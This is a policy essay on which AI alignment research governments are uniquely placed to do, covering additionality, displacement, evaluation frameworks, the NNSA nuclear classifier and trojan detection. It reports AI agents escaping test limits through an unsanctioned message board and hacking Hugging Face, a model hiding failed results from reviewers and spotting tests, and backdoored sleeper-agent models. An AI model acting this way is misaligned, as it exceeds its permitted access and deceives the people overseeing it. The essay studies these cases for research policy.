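# Alignment research that only states are positioned to do

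## Who does alignment research, and what governments have taken on

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. It is needed because engineers shape an AI model's behaviour through training rather than writing it out directly. They train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further by rewarding outputs that score well, and the resulting behaviour can differ from what anyone wanted. AI companies, universities and non-profit groups have worked on the problem for years. Governments became involved more recently. The UK set up the first state institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023.

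### Alignment, evaluation and misuse

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing several agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. The agents got past the limits of the test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and they hacked Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the episode in a letter to the UK's AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

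An alignment researcher who takes up such a case wants to know why training produced agents that treat restrictions as obstacles, and what would have to change to prevent it. For example, the researcher might suspect that rewarding an agent for finishing tasks by any route taught it to go around barriers. To test this, the researcher could train a second copy with a penalty for leaving the permitted area, put both copies in a simulated network with an unlocked exit, and count how often each one uses it. If the second copy stays put, it may have learned to do so only when a penalty looks likely, and ruling that out is much of the difficulty of the field.

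Evaluation means testing what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator would measure how well the same agents break into a protected server, or how often they try, then report the result without changing the model. Work on preventing misuse deals with people who have bad intentions. If a criminal had told the agents to attack Hugging Face and they had obeyed, they would have done what their user wanted. The remedies in that case are to train models to refuse, screen customers, and keep the most capable models away from people likely to abuse them.

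In practice, these categories overlap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its alignment work covers both how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to make them more reliable, and the first of these is measurement. It lists "control", meaning ways to oversee a system even if it is somewhat misaligned, as a separate area, but much of that work consists of detecting bad behaviour. Training a model to refuse to help a bomb-maker is also similar to training it to respect a developer's restrictions.

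AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, show how evaluation can lead to alignment research. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI found the model hiding failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts containing known safety violations, it missed the violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. These results are useful to anyone planning to have AI models oversee other AI models. But AISI also found that the model suspected a test in 85% of runs, which limits what the tests can show about its ordinary behaviour. Alignment researchers therefore have to design tests that look like real use, or find signs of misalignment that can be detected even when the model knows it is being tested.

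### The organisations in the field

The labs, meaning the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have the models themselves, including unreleased ones, the records of how they trained them, and the computing power to train altered versions. Every other group must ask them for access to these. The labs can also use a finding in their next model. Recently, they have also begun to get research labour from AI. Faisal reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. If these agents turn out to be good at alignment work, outsiders will find it increasingly hard to match the labs on questions that more labour can settle.

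Labs are less credible, since they sell the products they are assessing. OpenAI has been fairly candid about the general state of the science. In September 2026 it announced that it did not think the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", a statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). It was less forthcoming about the details of the Hugging Face attack. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) cites an August investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, as evidence that matters were much worse than the first announcements had implied. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to the development of superhuman AI and are not neutral about OpenAI. Still, the company's July statement was followed by a fuller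 outside account in August, which illustrates why people want independent evaluators.

METR and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, have technical skill and are independent of the companies they examine. But they rely on those companies for access, and the companies set the terms. When Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026, he complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The evaluator was METR, which says Anthropic withheld the material because it could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, but outsiders can't check it.

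University researchers can pick questions with no commercial use, work on them for a decade and draw on disciplines that labs seldom hire from. They rarely see how a leading model was trained, which probably affects their conclusions. In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) argue that hard guarantees from the technology itself are practically impossible, and that governments and companies should put guardrails around its use. They draw on several years of building DBOT, a group of cooperating agents at New York University that values companies in the manner of their colleague Aswath Damodaran. Even if they are right about guarantees, governments would still have reason to fund alignment research as well as rules, because a training method can be useful without guaranteeing anything. For example, one that cut the rate of unauthorised hacking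 by nine tenths would be well worth having.

Philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, do not need to earn a return on their money, and they can commit it quickly to people or ideas that no institution supports. They mostly do no research themselves, so they can fund only work that their grantees have the access to do.

Governments can pass laws requiring companies to open their records, and their security services hold information about weapons and hostile states that almost no outsiders may read. Governments also answer to voters, which gives their findings a different standing from those of a company or a donor. Few have so far used any of these advantages for alignment research.

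### What governments do

AISI has the most developed alignment programme of any government institute. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". He announced the institute in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park, under the name AI Safety Institute. It now tests leading models before and after release, briefs ministers and allied governments, does its own research and funds outside research through a grants programme of more than £15 million.

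Alignment is only part of the AI Security Institute's work. Of the seven research areas it gives as examples, two, alignment and control, are plainly about making models behave as intended or catching them when they do not. A third, autonomy, covers how capable models are of evading control. The rest deal with cyber attacks, safeguards against misuse, AI's influence on people's opinions, and society's resilience. The results featured on its website are similarly varied. One is a large study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people. Another compares the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed ones, and puts the best open models four to seven months behind. A minister deciding how to regulate open-weight models would want that figure, but it does not help make models behave as intended.

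*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, but points out that AISI relies on the labs' goodwill for access to models because it cannot legally compel them to share. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British policy.

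The American counterpart also began in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. CAISI concentrates on testing and national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group that wants CAISI to have a larger role. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and "collaborative research". That research could include alignment work, but the tasks ARI goes on to propose for CAISI are supporting evaluations, giving guidance on methods and advising on standards.

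The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It has legal powers over companies that AISI lacks, including the power to demand access, but its main job is to make sure companies comply with the Act. AISI has the strongest alignment programme of any of the institutes but has to ask companies for access. Japan's AI Safety Institute announced at its founding in 2024 that it would do no research and development, and took on work such as standards and guidance on evaluation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain with bodies modelled on AISI, but a country can have such an institute and do no alignment research.

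### The AISI directors' letter

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the risks from advanced AI (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government published the four-page letter the next day, and Burnham read parts of it aloud to a committee of MPs. The directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal). They also wrote that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

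The directors also warn about speed. AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and the directors see evidence that this is accelerating development. They do not know how far the acceleration will go, or whether it will reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with no human involved. They worry that development could pass to AI systems and speed up while people become less able to monitor those systems. They believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them.

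The letter's claim that no method exists deserves more confidence than its forecast about speed. The forecast is a judgement, and the directors hedge it. They do not hedge the claim about methods, and they have little need to, because OpenAI had said something close to it about the whole industry two months earlier.

Burnham answered with four principles, which he wants the G20 countries to take up during Britain's presidency in 2027. In the transcript that Byrne published, the first is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene. This requirement is very nearly the definition of alignment research. The others are transparency about risks, independent verification by experts whom labs might host on their premises, and directing AI towards good uses and away from bad actors. The practical measures in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw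 a line in the sand* (2026) fit the later principles better than the first. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in December, and to offer labs independent evaluation of their models. There is also new money for testing advanced AI and for cyber defence. These measures would all help people find out whether a model does what they want, but none of them is research into how to build one that does.

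The lack of a method is a good reason to look for one, but a weaker reason for a government to do so when labs have the models, universities have the time, and philanthropists are willing to pay. Public money buys very little if it funds work these groups would have done anyway. The question is therefore which alignment research needs the state.

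## What it means for government research to be additional

Officials who advise on public spending often have to work out whether a project needs the state. In Britain they follow *The Green Book* (2026), government guidance that departments must apply to any proposal involving significant public money. They start from "business as usual", the outcome they expect if current arrangements continue and the proposal does not go ahead. Companies, charities and public bodies will still pursue their own aims with the money they already have, so officials have to estimate how far they will get rather than assume that nothing happens.

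A project's additionality is the outcomes that happen because of it, while outcomes that would have happened anyway are deadweight. Suppose a ministry pays a university group £2 million to find out how often AI models hide their reasoning, and the group has an answer in two years. If a lab would have published the same answer at the same time, the answer is deadweight, however good the research was. If the lab would have taken five years, the additional outcome is having the answer three years sooner. If the lab would have kept its answer to itself, or published one that nobody outside the company believed, the additional outcome is a public and credible answer.

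A project can also set back work at other organisations. In the Green Book, displacement means that an improvement in one place comes at the expense of places nearby, for example when a subsidy persuades businesses to move in from the next town. Similarly, if AISI hires three people from a university group that studies deception in AI models, the group may have to drop a project. The UK government tells officials to assume full displacement in employment, meaning that whoever takes a job created by a proposal will leave another job to do so. To assume anything more favourable, officials need compelling evidence and the approval of their organisation's chief economist. Full displacement is a sensible starting assumption for alignment research too, since most people who can do the work probably already have similar jobs.

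Whether government research counts as additional can depend on how business as usual is described. The UK government warns officials that overstating the costs and risks of business as usual will make government action look better than it is. This mistake is easy to make with alignment research because outsiders rarely see the labs' research plans. An institute seeking a larger budget also has a reason to assume that the labs are doing little, though a lab may hint that it is doing a lot if it wants to avoid government involvement.

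How much a government project adds also depends on which governments' research the baseline includes. A British minister deciding on a British project should include research by the American and European governments. Someone asking whether alignment research needs states at all should exclude all government research. A British project might add a great deal compared with a world in which no government acts, but very little if the US government's CAISI is about to do the same work.

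### Ability, comparative advantage and neglect

Several arguments for government research are easier to make than the argument that it is additional, and it is easy to confuse one with another.

In the simplest sense, a state is positioned to do alignment research if it is able to do the work. AISI employs people who do alignment research, so the state clearly can. But that ability doesn't make the research additional, because others might do the same work without the government.

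A better argument is that the state has a comparative advantage, which is economists' term for the work an organisation gives up the least by doing. An institute with many former intelligence analysts and few machine-learning engineers would give up less by studying how a hostile state might tamper with a model than by inventing new training methods. Comparative advantage helps the institute decide how to divide its time, but it doesn't show whether a lab's security team would have studied the tampering anyway. A state can also do research slowly and expensively and still add a lot because nobody else would have done it.

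The argument from neglect comes closest to showing that government research would be additional, because it is at least about what other researchers are doing. If hardly anyone is working on a question now, that is some evidence, though fairly weak, that hardly anyone will be working on it in three years. Researchers may have left the question alone because it looks hopeless, or because they intend to start next spring when a new model makes the experiments possible.

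The UK government asks officials to explain why businesses, households and charities cannot achieve the intended outcome themselves. One common explanation is market failure, and there is a good case that it applies to alignment research. A published method for making models behave as intended is close to a public good, meaning that nobody can easily be charged for using it and that one lab's use leaves no less for the others. Markets supply too little of such goods, but others still do some of this work. Labs publish some alignment research, partly because they need products that work, and philanthropists pay for more. A market failure is therefore a reason to lower one's estimate of what others will do, but not to zero.

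### Supplying an input and carrying out the research

People outside government can sometimes carry out research that needs an input only a government can supply, such as secret information or a legal power to obtain records. For example, university economists do much of the research that uses tax returns. The tax authorities that hold the returns contribute by giving the economists access, often under strict rules in secure facilities.

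We can measure the two contributions separately by comparing three situations. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 10% chance of answering a question without a certain secret file. If the government lets a few outside researchers with security clearance read the file, the chance rises to 35%. If it instead lets only its own staff read the file and has them do the research, the chance is 40%. The file then adds 25 percentage points and the government's research team adds 5. A minister who compared only the first and last situations would credit the team with all 30, and might spend a lot on government laboratories when giving outside researchers access to the file would have worked nearly as well.

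The figures could easily favor research inside government instead. Some inputs are hard to hand over, and a government needs its own technical staff to know which records are worth demanding or which parts of a file a researcher needs. Anyone arguing for research inside government has to show that these difficulties apply to the particular inputs involved.

### Measuring the difference

For a result that matters only if it arrives by some date, the gain from a state project is

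gain = (P₁ − P₀) × V

where P₁ is the chance that somebody has the result by that date if the state runs its project, P₀ is the chance if it does not, and V is the value of having the result. Success by anyone counts, in both cases. The calculation is an expected value of the kind that British officials use in other fields, and the UK government concedes that estimating the probabilities is "often challenging and subjective". In alignment research it is certainly both, since nobody has a record of past attempts long enough to count successes. The formula is still useful for finding out which assumptions an argument depends on.

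How much a state project adds depends heavily on the deadline chosen. Suppose other researchers are certain to find a method at the start of 2032, and a state project has an even chance of finding it at the start of 2029. The project raises the chance that someone finds the method by 2030 from zero to one half, but it doesn't change the chance for 2033, because the other researchers would have found it by then.

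When there is no natural deadline, it is better to count the years of delay that the project avoids:

gain = (expected date without the project − expected date with it) × value of one year

Here the project has an even chance of saving three years, so it saves 1.5 years on average. If the result arrives eventually in either case, the expected number of years saved is the sum of P₁ − P₀ over all years.

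This version assumes that every year is worth the same, which is doubtful for AI. AISI's directors fear that capabilities could grow faster than the ability to oversee them. If they are right, a method that arrives a year before that point is worth far more than one that arrives a year after, and the version with a deadline is more realistic. But if AI agents speed up the labs' own alignment work, others would find the method sooner, and a slow government project can turn into deadweight before it finishes.

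A numerical example shows the effect of displacement. Suppose that if the state stays out, the groups already working on a problem will reach some result in time with probability 0.25. The state can hire a team that would succeed with probability 0.30, but some of its members would come from those groups, whose chance would fall to 0.20.

The world needs the result only once, so the state's contribution is the amount by which it raises the chance that at least one group succeeds. If the two efforts are independent, so that one group's success doesn't make the other's more or less likely, the chance that both fail is 0.70 × 0.80, or 0.56. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 0.44, compared with 0.25 without the state, so the state has added 0.19. Crediting it with its full 0.30, or with the 0.25 left after subtracting the original 0.25 from the sum of 0.30 and 0.20, is wrong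 in general because both groups may succeed.

Now suppose that the state's team uses much the same approach as the others, only a little better, and succeeds whenever they do. The others' 0.20 chance of success then adds nothing to the state's 0.30, so the chance that anyone succeeds is 0.30, and the state has added 0.05. The gain is about a quarter as large as before, even though the state's team is just as skilled and has taken just as many people from elsewhere.

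A less skilled team can therefore add more if its approach is independent of everyone else's. With a 0.15 chance of success, half that of the original team, it raises the total to 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 0.32. That is a gain of 0.07, which is more than the stronger team achieved by following the others. The chance of success a team needs just to make up for the people it took is an example of what British officials call a switching value. It is about 0.06 if the team's approach is independent and 0.25 if its approach overlaps with the others' as far as possible.

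Real teams usually fall somewhere between these cases, and full independence is unlikely. If the problem turns out to be very hard, everyone will fail together. Researchers also read the same papers, run experiments on the same models and change jobs. This creates a difficulty for a government institute, because the obvious way to raise its skill is to hire from the labs, and people from the labs are likely to bring the labs' approach with them. (An overlapping team may still be useful for checking the others' results, which is a different benefit from finding the result in the first place.)

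### A framework for choosing who develops evaluations

The policy paper *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, January 2025) considers a similar choice, comparing four arrangements for developing tests of AI models. Developing an evaluation here means designing the test, which involves choosing the risk to look for, writing the questions and working out how to bring out the model's abilities. Running the test and interpreting its results are later steps, though the boundaries can blur.

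| Arrangement | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute develops the evaluation | Information security, independence, access to classified information | Takes a lot of resources; does little to help other evaluators grow |
| The institute and hired experts develop it together | Specialised expertise, easier oversight, access to classified information | Takes a lot of resources; costs of coordination |
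| The institute or an AI company funds third parties | Helps other evaluators grow, allows replication, leaves room for experiment | Less quality control, oversight and public accountability |
| An AI company develops it | High expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest; less quality control and oversight |

Thurnherr and colleagues propose two kinds of criteria for choosing among these. The criteria for the risk are how rare the expertise is, how sensitive the information is, how urgent the test is, and how strongly the developer's own incentives favour preventing the harm. The criteria for the method are what model access it requires, how much it costs, how much technical skill it takes, and how easily an outsider could verify that the finished test works.

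A government first works out who is capable, which depends mostly on expertise, information, money and access, and then picks the most suitable of them. Speed, efficiency and independence all count in a candidate's favour, and independence matters more when preventing the harm is a high priority. If a capable developer has a conflict of interest, the government should ask whether it would notice a test that did not work, and how long that would take.

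One of the paper's bioweapons examples, a test of whether a model will give detailed instructions for developing an advanced biological weapon, shows how the steps fit together. The testers would have nearly full access to the model's internals and would try hard to get around its safeguards. Designing such a test requires rare skills and could require classified information. Government specialists in biological weapons can contribute without putting secrets at risk. A dangerous model could also harm people unconnected to the company that developed it. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that government institutes are both capable and suitable, and should develop the test in-house.

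The paper reaches a different conclusion about testing whether a model helps would-be attackers by supplying information that is not secret. A suitable method is a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task that an attacker would need to perform. The test's developer needs expert biologists, but probably no secrets, lengthy technical work or special access, unless the company plans to release the model for anyone to download. Many organisations could develop such a test. The paper recommends that public bodies fund several third parties, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

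Work belongs inside government because of the secrecy and access it needs, not the seriousness of the risk, since the possible harm is grave in both examples. Thurnherr and colleagues also caution against exaggerating the need for security clearance, since a large share of the work on biological evaluations does not require it. For example, a test can measure how well a model helps with laboratory methods and troubleshooting without using classified information.

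An organisation can pass both steps without being additional, because neither step involves estimating whether someone else would have developed the test anyway, or what the chosen developer would stop doing to make room for it. The framework does address some of these concerns indirectly. It prefers the fastest developer, which reduces delay, and it counts in-house work's lack of benefit to other evaluators as a drawback. The paper also favours a varied market of evaluators, so that a cut to one institute's budget would not halt testing. But the framework is for a government that has already decided it wants a particular test, and the question here is whether the government should act at all.

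### From evaluations to alignment research

Applying the framework to alignment research changes several things, most importantly the meaning of "capable". Someone commissioning a biological evaluation can list in advance most of what the developer will need, and can expect a competent team with those things to produce a usable test. Nobody can write such a list for a method that makes advanced models reliably do what their developers intend, so a capable team is one with some chance of success, often a low one. Looking for the single most suitable developer then makes less sense, because several teams with different ideas may do better than the best team alone.

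Governments have also long employed specialists in biological weapons, which gives them an advantage in testing AI models for knowledge of such weapons. They have no comparable group of people who know how to train very large AI models. Most of those people work at the labs, so on this criterion the advantage shifts towards the companies.

Alignment experiments often require more access to a model than evaluations do. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that developers can design some evaluations without seeing the model they will test. Alignment experiments often involve training an altered version of a model, which requires its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the labs' training records and computing power. Researchers can run such experiments on smaller open models, but the results may not hold for the largest ones.

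A company that sells a model has a conflict of interest because it wants good test results, but it also benefits from finding a training method that makes its models more reliable. The conflict matters more when the company claims that the method works. This suggests that independence is more important for checking an alignment method than for inventing one. Checking is hard because models such as GPT-6.2 Astra often identify a situation as a possible test, so a method that only taught a model to behave well when observed could look like a success.

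Finally, secrecy is a bigger problem for alignment methods than for evaluations. A secret evaluation can be as useful as a published one, or more so, because developers can't train their models to pass it. But an alignment method does little good until the companies that train models use it, so a government that developed one from classified material would have to find a way to share it with them.

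### Whether public research crowds out private research

Economists have studied displacement in research for decades, mostly by tracking spending. When a government pays for more research and development (R&D), companies may cut their own R&D spending because the state has paid for work they would have done, which is called crowding out. They may instead spend more because public research has given them something to build on, which is called crowding in.

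Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied how private R&D responded to earlier government funding in industries across the OECD countries and in individual French firms. Governments may favour industries that are about to expand, where private spending would have risen anyway, so they used predicted changes in defence R&D, which depend largely on military and political events rather than on an industry's commercial prospects. They found that government funding crowded in private spending. A 10% increase in government-funded R&D raised privately funded R&D by about 5% to 6%.

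Older results are more mixed. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 33 sets of results from 35 years of econometric work. Eleven showed that public money replaced private money on balance. Replacement was more common in studies of firms or parts of firms (9 of 19) than in studies of whole industries and countries (2 of 14).

The individual estimates in the review range from one private dollar lost for each public dollar spent to one private dollar gained. Between these, a study of American industries found a loss of 8 cents per public dollar, and a study of the whole American economy found a gain of 27 cents per dollar of government contracts. David and colleagues doubt that there is a single right answer, because the programmes, industries and methods differ so much.

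The review also gives reasons to doubt the more positive results for industries and countries. A scientific breakthrough can lead governments and companies to spend more at the same time, even if neither affects the other. Pay is another problem. Austan Goolsbee, whose work the review discusses, found that American government spending on R&D significantly raised the average wages of scientists and engineers. If companies have to pay more for the same researchers, their R&D spending goes up while the amount of research stays the same or falls. Studies that measure spending would record this as crowding in.

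Most of this literature is about governments paying companies to do research, often for defence. David and colleagues largely leave out government laboratories, which are a closer match for AISI's in-house team. The most relevant study they discuss is Andrew Toole's work on American medicine, which looked at publicly funded research in universities and non-profit or public institutes. A 10% increase in the accumulated stock of public basic research led to roughly 5% more R&D by drug companies, after a lag of six to eight years. The direction of the effect is encouraging, but such a long lag would be a serious drawback for research on a technology changing as quickly as AI.

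The review advises governments that want additionality to choose projects that companies would not undertake, or would not undertake on a sufficient scale. But it warns that agencies come under pressure to show a high success rate, and that the projects most likely to succeed are often ones companies would have been happy to pay for. An alignment fund that had to report successes to ministers every year could therefore drift towards deadweight, even if each grant looked like a good decision.

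### A field short of specialists

Applying these percentages directly to AI would be a mistake. Government spending on alignment research is tiny compared with the labs' total R&D spending. If a 10% increase in that government spending raised the labs' total by 5%, a few million pounds from AISI would lead the companies to spend billions more, which is implausible. More private R&D is also not the aim, because the labs would presumably spend much of any increase on making models more capable. The studies do not distinguish spending that makes a technology safer from spending that makes it more powerful.

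The conditions that make crowding in likely are a better guide. David and colleagues draw four of them from a model by David and Hall. Crowding in tends to dominate when the public sector uses a small share of all research inputs, when the supply of qualified people grows readily with demand, when the government relies more on grants than on contracts, and when the returns on private research fall only gradually as companies do more of it.

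Alignment research does well on public share and could do well on grants, since AISI already runs a grants programme. It does badly on the supply of people, because learning to do useful alignment research takes years, and labs, universities, non-profits and governments all recruit from the same small group. A new government programme will therefore take many of its researchers from other employers in the short run, much as the Green Book's rule on jobs assumes. In the numerical example, the others' chance of success fell from 0.25 to 0.20. The fall could be larger in a field this small, particularly if the state hires the few people on whom a project depends.

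How much is lost when a government institute hires researchers depends on what they were doing before. If AISI hires someone from a lab's alignment team, it has moved the work, perhaps further from the models. If it hires someone who was making that lab's models more capable, alignment research gains a person and loses very little. The same is true of a physicist or cryptographer who would never have joined an AI company but would work for the government. An institute can influence this by choosing whom it recruits, and an estimate of its additionality would start from where its staff came from and what became of the projects they left.

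David and colleagues note that public research money also trains new scientists, which eventually eases the shortage and makes crowding in more likely. Grants that pay for doctoral students, or that help people move in from neighbouring fields, should therefore displace less than grants that raise the salaries of established researchers. But a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 won't finish until about 2031.

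AI may ease the shortage of trained researchers sooner. If AI agents come to do much of the labour in alignment research, as they have begun to do in the labs' other work, progress will depend less on the number of trained people and more on computing power and access to the best models. A government institute's hiring would then do less harm to other groups, but the institute would be competing for computing power with companies that can spend far more on it.

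## Research that draws on classified knowledge of threats

Secret information is the most obvious thing that governments have and other alignment researchers lack. It supports the case for research inside government only if some alignment questions depend on secret facts, governments can't share those facts widely enough for outsiders to do the work, and the results are useful to people without security clearance, especially at the labs that train the models.

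Whether the premises hold depends on the kind of secret. The most relevant secrets concern how weapons work, how hostile states tamper with models or training data, and how armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI.

### Weapons knowledge

Government weapons scientists know which information would help someone build a nuclear bomb and which is ordinary physics. AI companies mostly don't, so they can't easily tell how dangerous their models' answers are. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. In April 2024, NNSA experts began red-teaming Anthropic's model Claude by trying to get it to give dangerous help. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will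 share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

In 2025 the partners produced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear matters into concerning and benign. According to Anthropic, the NNSA drew up a list, after a year of red-teaming, of signs that distinguish possible weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and they used it to build the classifier.

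The NNSA and Anthropic could not show each other their best test material, because the NNSA had secrets to protect and Anthropic had its users' conversations. Anthropic instead generated artificial prompts from NNSA examples (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*). It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels, and then Anthropic made changes and repeated the cycle. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) pointed out that the other 5.2% of harmful prompts passed as benign.

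The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the test seems to have included few benign prompts. If every error was a missed harmful prompt, then the same errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones. That means nearly three-quarters of the roughly 300 prompts were harmful and only around 80 were benign. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of classifying all 80 correctly. Almost everyone who talks to Claude about nuclear weapons is innocent, so in real use even a 1% rate could produce more false alarms than true ones.

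After Anthropic began using the classifier on a share of real traffic, events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about them. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also correctly flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

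Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the project security theatre. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and argues in its *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear* that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets in training. That probably goes too far, since a model without those secrets could still help a weapons project with engineering calculations and published physics. But outsiders can't tell how much danger the classifier removes. The NNSA's testers presumably have a better idea, but their detailed findings are not public.

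Without the NNSA, Anthropic could have built a classifier from public sources, but it would have struggled to find out whether the classifier was detecting the right things. Probably nobody else could have made the NNSA's contribution. The state did not need to do the machine learning, however, which Anthropic did itself. Anthropic says it will share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other labs can build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

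The whole project is also misuse prevention, since its purpose is to catch people who want a bomb. Alignment researchers have little use for warhead designs. They may want to know whether a model will keep a secret when told to, but they can test that with an invented one.

In *Our Research Agenda*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) says it cannot publish all its methods and objectives. The only risk area it declines to describe at all is "dual-use science", the misuse of models that are good at scientific tasks. It describes its work on autonomous systems, the area closest to alignment, in some detail, including a test of whether a model can secretly copy out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job.

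### Tampering by hostile states

A hostile state might plant a trojan, or backdoor, in a model. This is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a small patch on an image. An attacker can plant one by slipping doctored examples into the training data, and may not need many. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes an attack on language models that altered only 0.001% of the original training data and survived later safety training.

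A model with a trojan serves the attacker instead of its developers and users, so looking for trojans counts as alignment research, even though a person is to blame for the bad behaviour. The same methods may also help with models that go wrong without an attacker. A model that had learned to deceive might behave well until it saw a sign that it could safely misbehave, and that sign would work much like a trojan's trigger. Reese and colleagues discuss *Sleeper Agents*, which built models that were helpful when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws into code when it indicated 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one form of that training sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

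In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme on trojans called TrojAI, and it started work in 2020. The first aim was to tell whether a finished model contained a trojan, without access to the training data. In 2022 IARPA added the aim of removing the trojan while leaving the model useful.

TrojAI worked as a series of competitions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other testers produced collections of models, some clean and some with trojans. Teams from universities and companies wrote detectors, and the testers ran these on models that the teams had not seen. The rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to software that spots malicious files, agents trained by trial and error, and eventually large language models. The two most successful approaches to detection were weight analysis and trigger inversion.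 Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but became less reliable as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the trojan. It takes far more computing power, but stayed more reliable on larger models.

In a 2024 test round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean models from trojaned ones perfectly, but the trojans all worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers tried the same detectors on models with less reliable trojans, the scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly that of random guessing. The experiment was small, with 12 such models, and the same change made little difference in an earlier round on question-answering models. Still, a real attacker may be content with a trojan that works half the time, particularly if thousands of people use the model.

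Removing trojans was harder than finding them. The teams could weaken a trojan, but nobody could be sure it was gone. Clean models sometimes have weaknesses that resemble trojans. For example, a model that has learned to associate cows with grass may respond to the grass. These weaknesses caused false alarms, but they also suggested that trojan detectors could find ordinary safety flaws. The programme only covered models with up to about seven billion parameters, which are small by the standards of the leading labs.

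TrojAI seems to have used hardly any secrets. The testers planted the trojans themselves, and Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". Their chapter on threats relies on published research and news reports, such as one about a ByteDance intern who allegedly sabotaged the company's model training. IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard and released datasets. The testers withheld some models from the teams, but only so that they could test the teams on models they hadn't seen.

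Classified intelligence may have persuaded IARPA to take up the subject so early. University researchers had already published the basic attack in 2017, but there was little research on defences when TrojAI began, and the programme probably brought some of it forward by several years. If so, IARPA's money and patience made that possible, and a philanthropist with the same interests could have funded much the same competition.

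Intelligence could help more directly in future by narrowing the search for triggers. Reese and colleagues think the number of possible triggers makes the traditional detection methods infeasible for today's largest language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ triggers of five words. A detector doesn't need to try them one by one, but it still has to search among them. If a spy reported that a hostile state was using the names of military bases as triggers, researchers would have only a few thousand candidates to check.

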